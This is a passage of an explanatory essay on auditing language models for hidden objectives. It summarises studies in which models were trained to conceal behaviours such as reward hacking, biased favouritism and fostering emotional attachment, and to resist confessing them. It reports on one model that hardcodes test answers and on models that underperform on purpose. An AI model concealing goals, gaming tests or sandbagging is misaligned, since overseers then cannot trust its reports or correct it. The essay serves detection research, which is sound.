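The most direct test is to plant a goal in a model and see whether other people can discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams who didn't know the objective identified it. Tests like this need many skilled people, and nobody can take the same one again after learning the answer.

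Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an investigator agent built from Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, trying to make users emotionally attached, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They taught half of the models their behaviour through sample conversations and half through invented documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess.

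The investigator questioned a target model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had a second model write the openings of many different texts, which the target then continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that examined or altered the target's internal activity did less well. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the models often reported misalignment they didn't have.

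Success depended heavily on how the model was trained. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. No tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points for the hardest group.

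The model that favoured Anthropic researchers shows why finding the right context matters. The investigator rarely discovered this favouritism by talking to the model. But when a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. That clue led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies and then to identify the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

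In other cases, the investigator had good evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the tests. A tool for examining the model's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Even a tool that reveals something relevant may not help an investigator who doesn't know what to test next.

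### From planted goals to goals that arose in training

These results apply only partly to goals that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerged more diffusely. The investigator also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether a lasting goal exists, let alone when it would appear.

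The opposite may also be true, because Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their models to resist confession, whereas a goal that arose by accident might come with no tendency to hide it. The CoinRun agent, for example, did nothing to hide that it was running to the right. The difficult case is a model that acquires a goal in training and also learns to hide it. In a different auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

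The uncertainty greatly affects how much evidence a clean audit provides. Suppose again that the probability of a lasting goal is 0.2 and, generously, that the audit never raises a false alarm. The best tool found the planted behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models. If it worked as well on the model in question, finding nothing would lower the probability to 0.03. At the hardest group's average of 22.2%, finding nothing would lower it only to 0.16, and nobody knows which group a new model resembles more.

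Most of the planted behaviours are also dispositions rather than goals. A model that always flatters users needn't be trying to achieve anything by it. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave every model a prompt saying that it was PRISM-4, a fictitious AI system, so the behaviours may have belonged to that persona. An auditor who correctly reported that a model favoured Russia would still have to change the persona to find out whether the preference extended beyond it.

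A closer match would be models that acquired unintended goals through ordinary rewards, as in CoinRun and other experiments on goal misgeneralisation. Researchers could give auditors such a model without telling them about its training, then check their answer by moving the coin. But the best-understood examples so far are mostly small networks in simple games. Auditors would learn more from language models that picked up a goal in one kind of task and carried it into another, but researchers could mark the auditors' answers only after establishing for themselves that the goal had carried over.
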